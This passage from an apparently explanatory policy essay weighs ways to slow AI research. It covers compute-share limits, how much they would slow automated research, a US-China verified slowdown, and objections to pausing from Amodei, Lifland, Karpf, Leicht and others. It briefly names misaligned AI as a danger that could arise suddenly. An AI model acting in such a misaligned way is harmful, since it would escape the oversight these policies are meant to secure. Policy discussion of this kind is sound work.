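The shares would leave 5 percent of a company's computing power for making models more capable. For a company that now spends half its computing power on research, this is a tenfold cut. Under the square-root formula for labour and chips, software progress would be about three times slower if the company could keep as many agents running, and up to ten times slower if it had to cut them in proportion. A laboratory with a multiplier of 10 would drop to between 1 and 3, and a three-day delay would allow 3 to 10 days of progress instead of 30. These estimates are rough. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a different rule, under which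 halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can do. But its model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so it is a poor guide to the case where a limit would matter most.

The rule about older models slows research more when research is moving faster. A nine-month-old model is nine months behind at the reference pace, but at a multiplier of 10 it would be behind by more than seven years of progress at that pace, and research would slow down sharply. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development have little reason to oppose the rule, because on their view it would change little.

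Limits on computing power are also harder to abuse than halt orders because they apply equally to every frontier company. The project admits that a government could more easily use limits based on risk estimates to punish one firm. In his November essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block internal training and use as well as public releases, through a defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, because people cannot yet assess the risks well.

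For the longer term, the project's essay *AI 2040* proposes a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Companies would reveal everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

### Objections to slowing down

In his November essay, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. Their disagreement stems from different estimates of how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project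 adds that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

An early pause may also waste time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict when extra time will be most valuable, and favors limits that people can adjust. It proposes a hard cap on computing power for research, with a rising tax below the cap. The cap is meant for dangers that arise suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax for those that grow smoothly. This matches the distinction between threshold and proportional harm, and suggests that a single measure will not handle both well.

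Slowing research could be followed by a rush. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. Relaxing a limit in steps would avoid a sudden end, but a company could still evade the limit.

Others doubt that the companies would slow down at all. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of it and that Elon Musk would never slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan in September, but approving of a plan is much easier than following it. Karpf agrees that competition is driving companies towards bad outcomes, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, so a common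 speed limit could protect its position. Public rules and outside auditors would address part of this objection, but a limit that freezes the companies' relative positions would still favour the leader.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because development might resume under worse conditions. Leicht still wants governments to prepare ways to slow AI down. Limits on computing power look easy to game, so Leicht would combine them with safety requirements and direct limits on progress. If governments don't prepare, Leicht expects frightened politicians to "just shut down a lab or two".

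The Institute for Progress proposes deciding now which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous and slowing them only if they appear. At a multiplier of 2, this might never require more than monitoring. At a multiplier of 30, officials would have very little time between seeing that research had become too dangerous and needing a limit to take effect, so they would have to set up the limit before they knew whether they needed it.
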